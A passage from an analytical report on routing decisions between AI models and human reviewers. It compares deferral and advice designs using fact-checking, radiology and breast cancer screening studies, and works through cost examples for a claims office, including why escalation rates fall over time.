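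It is less clear whether reviewers would adjust to a new mixture of true and false statements without being told about it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if the model accepted the statements most likely to be true and left the rest to people, reviewers would be right on 65.3% of the remaining statements if they adjusted and 61.2% if they didn't. They did not test this version with people.

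### Fatigue and volume

The same experiment gives limited evidence about fatigue. With the AI's assessment on screen, people who started with this arrangement spent an average of 58 seconds per statement and looked things up for 71% of statements. Among everyone who used it, including those who came to it later, the figures were 45 seconds and 63%. Accuracy barely differed, so most of the extra speed probably came from practice.

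Professionals showed a similar pattern. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays. They became faster as they got used to the software, and the order of the cases had no detectable effect on the quality of their diagnoses. Some completed 240 readings, about 11 hours of work, but these were spread over at least six weeks. Neither experiment resembles a full shift of difficult cases. An office could learn more by comparing its own reviewers' accuracy early and late in the day.

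### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, four Polish centres began using AI assistance regularly at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

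HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The link with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational and covered only about three months before and three months after the change, so another change at the centres could explain part of the fall. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period.

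The doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Romańczyk told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the AI (Rogelberg, 2025). Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 professional recruiters is consistent with this explanation. The recruiters assessed 44 job applications, and those with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one or none, according to an account quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

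In both studies, the AI advised people on cases they still handled themselves. Deferral takes the routine cases away, which could weaken a reviewer's sense of what a normal case looks like. But the reviewer still has to work out each escalated case, and can't rely on the model's answer if the system hides it. The colonoscopy result is therefore only indirect evidence about deferral. If a reviewer's accuracy on group C fell by six points, to 79%, escalation would cost the office $750 more than full automation.

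As a precaution, the office can keep sending reviewers some routine claims for practice. Each group A claim sent for this purpose costs the office $6, which includes the $5 fee and $1 for the reviewer's slightly higher error rate. Sending 250 would cost $1,500, which the office would recover if the practice kept accuracy on group C two points higher than it would otherwise be.

### What to show the reviewer

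Bondi and colleagues tested what information a reviewer should see. Each person judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions: the screen showed a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither. The table shows the percentage of photographs people judged correctly. The figures in the second row are approximate and derived from averages the researchers report.

| | Deferral not mentioned | Deferral mentioned |
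|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

People did better when told that the model had deferred and worse when shown its prediction. The prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The loss was larger because a greater share of answers could get worse than could improve. Where the model was right, 70% of people's unaided answers were already correct, so only 30% could improve. Where it was wrong, 55% of unaided answers were correct and could get worse.

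If those two effects stayed the same elsewhere, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. The claims model is right on 70% of group C, so showing its estimate might raise the reviewer's accuracy by a percentage point. This is a rough guess, since the effects come from one set of photographs, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every task. When two experts on the Serengeti data took the same test, mentioning the deferral helped both, but the effects combined somewhat differently.

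The benefit of mentioning the deferral may also fade. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but they didn't measure time or effort. The message appeared on half the photographs in the experiment, but it would appear on every case in a real review queue, and reviewers might soon stop noticing it.

The radiology study also found that the AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt when it was uncertain. A router based on confidence escalates those uncertain cases. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' agreement with a panel of five specialists, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to its own.

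Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds of disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to three to one, or 75%. If the AI's prediction is based only on that shadow, it adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 75%. A doctor who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by three again and arrives at nine to one, or 90%.

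Information the model didn't have was more useful. Seeing the patient's clinical history, including vital signs and laboratory results, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's. So the office should give the reviewer of an escalated claim the garage's phone number and anything else the model couldn't use, along with a note that the model was unsure. It would be safer to leave out the model's estimate until a trial with the office's own reviewers shows that it helps.

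### Teaching people when to rely on a model

If reviewers see the model's answers, training might help them judge which ones to trust. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this with 150 online workers who answered questions about short texts. For each question, a worker could write an answer or press a button to let the AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

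One group of 50 people first worked through nine examples chosen to show where the AI was strong and weak. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, and wrote down a lesson in their own words. A control group had no training but, unlike the trained group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Overall, the two groups did about equally well, scoring 58.2 and 57.6 on a 0-to-100 measure of how closely an answer's words match those of the right answer. The trained workers did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6), but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8). Because the control group had extra information, the comparison may understate the value of training.

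Only half the trained workers wrote down the right lessons, for example that the AI was good at a particular topic. Those workers scored 62.8, and the other half scored 53.5. People who spot the pattern may also be better at answering the questions, which could explain some of the gap. A real model's errors rarely follow topics so neatly, so its weaknesses would probably be harder to teach.

Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and fact-checking studies, suggested another approach in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Besides training people, developers could train AI tools to focus on information people don't already use. Such a tool might be less accurate on its own, but reviewers would be less likely to count the same evidence twice.

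### Dividing cases or giving advice

The fact-checking experiment compared two setups. In the first, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. In the second, people decided every statement with advice from the AI. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own and the average time people spent per statement, with statements the AI decided counted as zero time.

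| Arrangement | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's advice on every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| Divided, people don't see the AI's assessment | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Divided, people see the AI's assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

AI advice made people 3.5 points more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than either approach, and took less than half as much human time as giving people advice. Once the statements were divided, also showing people the AI's assessment made no significant difference.

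Advice fell short because people often overruled the AI when it was confident and right. They were too sure of their own judgement, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy under advice by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. The radiologists, by contrast, didn't overrate themselves but gave the AI too little weight. Different kinds of reviewer may therefore need different training.

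For the radiologists, too, the best arrangement gave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. It would have given many more cases to radiologists with AI help if they had correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that the best arrangement depends on the AI's accuracy, how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's, and how badly the person misjudges that overlap.

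A lack of overlap may also explain why seeing the AI's assessment did not harm the fact-checkers' performance on uncertain statements. They could search the web while GPT-4o could not, and their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the model's. By contrast, the radiologists studied the same X-rays as the AI, and Bondi and colleagues' participants saw the same photographs as their model.

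Studies of advice can seem to conflict because they use different standards of success. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which most studies found that a person and an AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. Advice that falls short of this standard can still help people do better than they would without it, as it did for the fact-checkers. Some advice doesn't meet even this lower standard. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Showing people its verdicts did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but showing them fact-checks written by people did.

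Having the AI advise people is the natural choice where the law or an organisation's rules require a person to make every decision. It is most promising when the AI is clearly more accurate than the people it advises, they are willing to follow it, and each has information the other lacks. Dividing the cases between the AI and people suits an organisation that is allowed to automate decisions, has a model whose high confidence is reliable, and is short of reviewers' time. It also avoids asking people to weigh a confident prediction against their own judgement, which both groups in these studies did badly.

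As models improve, people can add less under either arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the fact-checking results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming that people would respond to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's. The AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements, people with its advice on 83.0%, and the divided system on 86.7%. The divided system would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%.

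The calculation maximises accuracy but leaves out the cost of people's time. With GPT-4o, the divided system needed about 20 human reviews for each additional right answer compared with the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would need about 35. An error costs the claims office as much as ten reviews, so the office would lose money with either model.

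## Results in breast cancer screening

Most experiments on how people handle escalated cases took place in controlled settings. Breast screening programmes have tested similar systems in working clinics, on hundreds of thousands of women.

In most European programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a consensus meeting usually settles the matter. The clinic recalls the woman for more tests if the radiologists still suspect cancer. In a large German study, clinics recalled 42 of every 1,000 women, took biopsies from 10 and found cancer in 6.

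Breast cancer screening suits the study of routing because every scan already gets two independent opinions and programmes record what happens to the women afterwards. But its labels are selective, because a clinic quickly learns whether a woman has cancer only if it recalls her. If everyone misses a cancer, it may be found when the woman develops symptoms before her next screening, which doctors call an interval cancer.

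### Who reads each scan

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies and grouped the designs by what the AI does. The AI can replace one of the two radiologists, sort the scans so that some need fewer readers, or only mark suspicious areas on the screen. The table shows who reads which scans in a 2022 simulation and in three later studies, PRAIM, MASAI and AITIC. The three later studies all combine sorting with some form of marking or warning.

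| Design | Lowest AI scores | Middle AI scores | Highest AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| 2022 simulation (replaces one reader's work) | AI alone: normal | Radiologist | AI alone: suspicious |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists, who may see a "normal" tag | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, who may get a warning |
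| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| AITIC, Spain (AI strategy) | Nobody | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |

### A simulation on past scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a method they call decision referral, which works like the claims office's simple router. The AI labels a scan normal if it scores below a low cut-off and suspicious if it scores above a high one, and a radiologist decides the rest. For these remaining scans, the researchers used the decisions radiologists had made during the original screening.

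The method was tested on 2,793 scans with cancer and 80,058 normal ones, from two German sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Who decides | Scans correctly cleared by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
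| Combined, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Combined, most automated | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Combined, most sensitive | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women, but in the main setting the two together did better than either alone. The combination found 26 more of every 1,000 cancers than the radiologist did, and it wrongly flagged about 100 fewer of every 10,000 healthy women. The AI could help despite being weaker overall because it made few mistakes on scans it gave very high or very low scores. Its AUROC, the chance that a scan with cancer scores higher than a normal one, was 0.982 on those scans and 0.951 on all scans.

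Leibig and colleagues compared their system with one radiologist, although two normally read each scan. They counted only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. Cancers that both radiologists had missed therefore did not affect the AI's measured sensitivity, whether it found them or not. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all the AI's confident decisions, although in practice they could overrule them.

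Vara, the Berlin company that makes the AI, paid for the study and employed several of its authors. The authors who did not work for Vara controlled the data.

In the main setting, the AI takes over 63% of one reader's work, or about 32% of all readings in a double-reading programme. If both readers used it, it would take over 63% of all readings, but no radiologist would look at those scans.

### CoDoC, a router that learned from clinicians' errors

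CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and their partners published in 2023, learns when to use an existing AI's prediction and when to use the clinicians' opinion. Training it requires the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis for each past case.

Suppose the AI was right on 90% of past scans with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, and clinicians were right on 94% of them. For scans with scores below 0.1, the AI was right on 99.5% and clinicians on 99%. If all errors matter equally and reviews are free, the system should hand clinicians the scans with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 and keep those below 0.1.

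On past scans from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, while missing the same share of cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested, without missing more cases.

Google funded the work, and many of the authors were employees who owned its stock. The main weakness is that all the results come from past data. The clinicians formed their opinions during their ordinary work, not while reading a queue of scans that CoDoC had chosen for them.

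### PRAIM: tags and warnings in German clinics

The PRAIM study tested a later version of Vara's AI in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara employees were among the authors.

The AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans. The radiologist first read these scans without help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

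Radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software, and to the control group otherwise. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

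Radiologists' free choice of software is also PRAIM's main weakness. Some used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, so suspicious scans were more common in the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They compared scans with the same tag and the same pair of readers, and gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

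The adjustment makes a large difference. Without it, the AI group's detection rate was only 8% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate was 16% higher instead of slightly lower. The researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check can't rule out remaining bias.

#### What if nobody read the normal scans?

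Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no one had read the scans tagged normal. The workload would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15.0% lower.

In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged normal and found 20 cancers, or about one per 95 recalls. For the other scans, they found one cancer per six recalls. Leaving the scans tagged normal unread would therefore have avoided many false alarms and missed few of the cancers that radiologists found.

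This scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. But 16 of every 1,000 scans they read would have a detected cancer, up from 6, and they may not adjust well to the change.

The calculation also can't include cancers that radiologists overlooked in tagged scans. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. The numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers) and the groups were not random, but the difference is consistent with the tag making radiologists less attentive. Follow-up over two to three years should reveal more of the missed cancers.

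### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by assigning women at random. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women entered either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, scored scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

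A score of 10 is meant to pick out roughly the riskiest tenth of scans. If it does, 90 of every 100 scans are read once and 10 are read twice, for a total of 110 readings, compared with 200 under standard double reading. That is 45% fewer readings, close to the trial's 44%. A design that keeps one human reader for every scan can cut readings by at most half.

An earlier analysis of the trial found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026). Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A fall in interval cancers is a better sign of success, because screening could often have caught these cancers earlier.

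Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published those results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI would be no more than 20% higher than the rate without it, a margin set in advance. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly passed the test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

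Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening found more cancers. The extra cancers found would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if the interval-cancer rate had not changed. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless in-situ findings are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

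The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial. Its main weakness as evidence about routing is that it changed two things at once. The AI decided how many radiologists read each scan and also marked where they should look. Removing a second reader cannot by itself find more cancers, so the gain probably came from the marks or from extra attention to scans with high scores. MASAI also didn't test full automation, because a radiologist read every scan.

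### AITIC: low-risk scans without a reader

In the Spanish AITIC trial, radiologists did not read low-risk scans under the AI strategy (Elías-Cabot et al., *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026). The trial included 31,301 women who attended routine screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. About 55% had a standard mammogram, and the rest had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays.

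Every scan went through both strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, Transpara classified scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The table combines the published results with counts from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial.

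| | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |

The AI strategy was better at finding cancer, but its recall rate failed the non-inferiority test, which allowed an increase of at most 5%. Roughly 220 extra recalls led to 30 additional cancers being found, or one per seven recalls, close to the standard strategy's one per eight. Whether the extra recalls are worthwhile depends on how many of the added cancers needed treatment. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), the AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers and 35% more in-situ ones.

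The results also differed by type of scan. On standard mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same, and the workload still fell by 65.5%.

The 63.6% saving is in the number of readings, not in reading time. The trial's registry entry on trials.co, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, describes a plan to multiply the number of readings by their average length. Normal scans are quicker to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. If the times in Córdoba were similar, the AI strategy would save about half of the radiologists' reading time.

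#### Cancers in the unread scans

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which 24 were found only by the standard strategy and 54 only by the AI strategy. Eleven of the 24 were in scans that the AI had scored as low risk. Radiologists using the AI strategy read the other 13 scans but missed the cancers.

ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with its product to 54 missed without it. The fairer comparison is 24 to 54, because the AI strategy's total should include the 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using the AI.

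The 11 missed cancers are still the best measure of the harm from the routing itself. Leaving 19,917 scans unread saved 39,834 readings, so the programme would have missed one cancer for about every 3,600 readings saved. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer in 91% of these cases, which must mean 10 of the 11. Those cancers were probably hard to see, and a programme with a single reader might have missed several of them too.

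#### Why pairing differs from real automation

Each woman was in both groups, so differences between women could not affect the comparison. This design also meant that no woman depended on the AI alone. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read even the low-risk scans, which is how the trial found the 11 cancers. Without those readings, the women with those cancers would have received a normal result.

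The design also makes it impossible to compare interval cancers between the strategies. If both strategies miss a cancer, it counts against both. If one finds it, the woman receives treatment, and nobody learns whether it would have caused symptoms before her next screening.

The radiologists' behaviour might also change under real automation. During the trial, the clinic's staff still read every normal scan under the standard strategy, so they kept the routine practice that automation would remove. They may also have known that colleagues would read the same scans. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how a team would perform after years of seeing only the scans an AI finds suspicious.

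The registry entry names the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba as the sponsor, not the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical. ScreenPoint warns that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a human reader. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues say they want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any clinic adopts such a workflow. The trial's main weakness is that it tested automation with a full human safeguard in place.

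### Why live results differ from simulations

In the mostly retrospective studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, programmes with AI found about as many cancers as standard ones (1% more, with an interval from 4% fewer to 7% more). Designs that used AI to sort the scans recalled 11% fewer women. But the later MASAI and AITIC trials found 29% and 15% more cancers, respectively, and AITIC recalled more women.

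Past data rarely show whether the AI was right when it alone suspected cancer, because a woman usually had no further tests if both radiologists cleared her scan. In a live study, radiologists can recall her and find out. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of 10,889 women in Scotland. The AI flagged 1,345 scans that double reading had cleared. Radiologists looked at them again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. A simulation using past data would probably have counted most of those 11 as false alarms.

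The live trials also gave radiologists the AI's marks or warnings, whereas many simulations only changed who read the scan. Some of the difference in results therefore comes from testing a different intervention.

Simulations also rely on assumptions about how people will respond. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every warning about a suspicious scan. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted only 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (48%). The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but nobody yet knows how many of the rejected ones were correct. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers settled disagreements on past scans from two British centres. They corrected many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

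A threshold may also behave differently in a live clinic. De Vries and colleagues used thresholds chosen on earlier scans from the same site. The AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier study, possibly because of chance or new software in the X-ray machines. The vendor had advised recalibrating the AI, but the researchers lacked the time and approvals. The AI could not process about 10% of scans because they fell outside its intended use. The study's main workflow, part of which was simulated, cut readings by up to 31%, but including the women whose scans could not be processed would lower this to about 28%.

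De Vries's team included employees of the AI's vendor, though the researchers analysed the data in a secure system to keep the analysis independent. The study was also small, and its three-year follow-up for interval cancers isn't complete.

Live studies can still mislead if they aren't randomised. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found 22% more cancers with AI, with an interval from 8% to 37%. In three randomised or paired trials, the increase was 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers warn that bias in who receives AI could produce this pattern, and they treat MASAI as the most reliable evidence. Their review covered work up to the end of 2025, so it did not include AITIC.

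### Routing by risk score alone

Most of these systems route scans by the AI's risk score, without estimating whether a radiologist would do better on a particular scan. MASAI and AITIC used fixed thresholds on Transpara's risk scale. Second readers therefore spend their time on the scans most likely to show cancer, which may not be the ones where they are most likely to correct the first reader.

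Leibig and colleagues went a little further by choosing their two cut-offs based on how well the AI and the radiologists' recorded decisions worked together on past scans. This accounts for the radiologists' average accuracy on the scans they receive, but not for the kinds of scan they find difficult. In the main workflow that de Vries and colleagues studied, the AI replaced the second reader only if neither it nor the first reader recommended a recall. That router uses the first reader's decision on each scan, but it doesn't learn when the reader tends to be wrong.

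In AITIC, nine of the 11 cancers in unread scans were in tomosynthesis scans. The rate was about 10 per 10,000 unread tomosynthesis scans, compared with 2 per 10,000 unread mammograms, although the same cut-off applied to both. The difference is uncertain with so few cancers, but radiologists may have a larger advantage over the AI on tomosynthesis, which a risk score can miss. A router that learned this could use a lower cut-off for leaving tomosynthesis scans unread.

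CoDoC learned from clinicians' errors, but it can relate those errors only to the AI's score. It can learn that clinicians do better than the AI on scans scored between 0.2 and 0.3, but it treats two scans that both score 0.25 the same way, even if one is of a kind that clinicians often misread. It would also be unable to distinguish the claims office's garage repairs from its owner repairs, because both have a confidence score of 70%.

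No one appears to have published a prospective test, in breast screening, of a router trained on reviewers' errors. PRAIM, MASAI, AITIC and the Scottish study did not use such a router, and CoDoC's published results are retrospective. None of the 13 studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review is such a test either. Most used the vendor's standard cut-off or one fixed in advance. One study chose its cut-off so that the AI would pass on to radiologists every cancer they had found in a set of past scans, but this method does not account for radiologists' mistakes.

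Double-reading programmes already store two independent opinions on every scan and the results of any biopsy, so a lack of records does not explain the lack of trials. A trial could randomly assign women to a router that uses only the risk score or to one that also learns from radiologists' errors, with the same number of human readings in each group. Any difference in cancers found, recalls or interval cancers would measure the value of learning from those errors.

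## Why escalation rates fall

MASAI and AITIC kept their thresholds fixed, but an organisation that runs a deferral system for years will retrain the model, move the threshold and redesign the work around it. The share of cases that reach a person can then fall because the model has improved, the threshold is lower, incoming cases are easier, the process has changed, or users give up before they reach a person. A manager who takes the fall as proof of a better model may therefore be wrong.

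### Five ways to reach the same rate

Suppose the claims office reviews all 1,500 claims in group C one year and only 600 the next, so its escalation rate falls from 15% to 6%. The 900 claims no longer reviewed are representative of the group, and reviewers are still right on 85% of the claims they see.

If retraining raises the model's accuracy on those 900 claims from 70% to 92%, the model gets 72 of them wrong and the total cost falls from $31,750 to $24,100. If a manager instead lowers the threshold so that the system automates those claims without retraining, accuracy stays at 70%, the model gets 270 wrong, and the total cost rises to $34,000.

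Redesigning the form could work as well as retraining the model. If the office asked for an invoice number that software checks with the garage, the old model might have enough information to be right on 92% of the 900 claims. A change in the mix of claims could also lower the cost. If customers send 900 fewer group C claims and 900 more of the easy group A claims, the cost falls to $20,950 even though the system is no better.

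Customers may also drop out. Suppose 900 people with escalated claims get tired of waiting and withdraw. The office pays for only 600 reviews and records no decision on the withdrawn claims, so its accounts show a total cost of $20,500, the lowest of all. If 600 of the withdrawn claims were valid, and leaving a valid claim unpaid costs $50, the same as wrongly refusing it, the true cost is $50,500.

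| Reason for the fall to 6% | Wrong outcomes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No fall (15% escalated) | 485 | $31,750 |
| Better model, or better information on the form | 422 | $24,100 |
| Lower threshold | 620 | $34,000 |
| Easier claims | 359 | $20,950 |
| Customers give up | 950 | $50,500 |

The office can separate some of these causes by running last year's model and threshold on this year's claims. If the old system would still escalate 15%, the claims haven't become easier. If it would escalate only 6%, the new model contributed little to the fall. Running the new model with the old threshold shows how much the threshold change contributed. To detect people who drop out, the office has to count a claim as escalated when the router sends it on, not when a reviewer closes the file.

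These comparisons don't show whether the new model is right about the claims it no longer escalates. Retraining may only have inflated its confidence scores, which would lower the escalation rate even if nobody changed the threshold.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the escalation rate can fall when the model stays the same. In one simulation, a reviewer who never errs works through a queue of escalated questions. When the cost of a review rose from zero to half the cost of an error, the share of questions escalated fell from 48.7% to 18.7%, and the system's overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 80.2%. A slower reviewer had a similar effect. Overall accuracy was 99.4% when the reviewer cleared each question at once, and 77.1% when the reviewer had only a one-in-five chance of finishing a question in each round. Escalating less was a sensible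 response to more costly or slower reviews, but a manager who saw only the falling rate could have mistaken it for progress.

### Learning from escalated cases

Escalations often lead to a better model. A reviewer answers each escalated claim, and the office can add that answer to its training data. The model was unsure about these kinds of claim, so they usually teach it more than the same number of easy ones. After retraining, more claims of those kinds score above the threshold, and the model's coverage grows. Reviewers then answer the claims that are still escalated, and those answers go into the next round of training.

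An organisation can start with no training data. The company in Keswani and colleagues' hiring example does this, and its model gradually takes over most of the decisions.

Much of the experimental evidence uses a large language model in place of the human reviewer. In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) combined a simple statistical classifier, the small language model BERT and the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. At first, all texts went to GPT-3.5. Its answers trained both the smaller models and the routers that decided when to pass a text on. Over time, the smaller models came to handle most of the texts. On four tasks, including judging film reviews and detecting hate speech, the system was about as accurate as the large model alone and cut computing costs by up to 90%.

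An office that rents its model may be unable to retrain it. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the weaker model unchanged. When the stronger model solves a question that the weaker one deferred, it also writes a general strategy for solving similar problems. The system stores the strategy and adds it to the weaker model's instructions when a similar question arrives. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weaker model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the stronger, the method cut calls to the stronger model by up to 48% and raised the whole system's accuracy by up to 6.4%. Three of the four main tests used mathematics problems that come in many variants, which suits a method based on similar past questions. Wu and colleagues also prove that the limit on the weaker model's error rate can tighten as strategies accumulate. The proof assumes that the strategies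 reduce the number of wrong answers above the threshold, and an office would still have to check that assumption.

Airbnb tried a related loop with its own customer support staff. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), staff compared suggested replies, explained why they did or didn't use them, checked whether the articles the system had found were relevant, and reported missing information. This feedback cut the time between rounds of retraining from months to weeks. In a US pilot, the helpfulness of the replies improved by 8.4%, and staff adopted 4.5% more of them. The staff were still handling the conversations, so these gains don't show how many the system could have handled alone.

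### What the loop misses

Reviewers label only the escalated cases. After the office's escalation rate falls to 6%, the office receives new labels for 600 claims and none for the other 9,400. This is a form of the selective-labels problem, and it gets worse as the system automates more.

A lucky early run can leave an office permanently overestimating its model's accuracy. Suppose the office starts receiving a new kind of claim, on which the model is right 70% of the time. It reviews five of these claims, then automates the whole kind if the model got at least 90% of them right. The model has a 17% chance of getting all five right. If it does, the office stops reviewing these claims, receives no more labels for them and never finds out that the model is wrong on 30% of them. An unlucky start does less harm, because the office keeps reviewing claims and the new labels correct its estimate.

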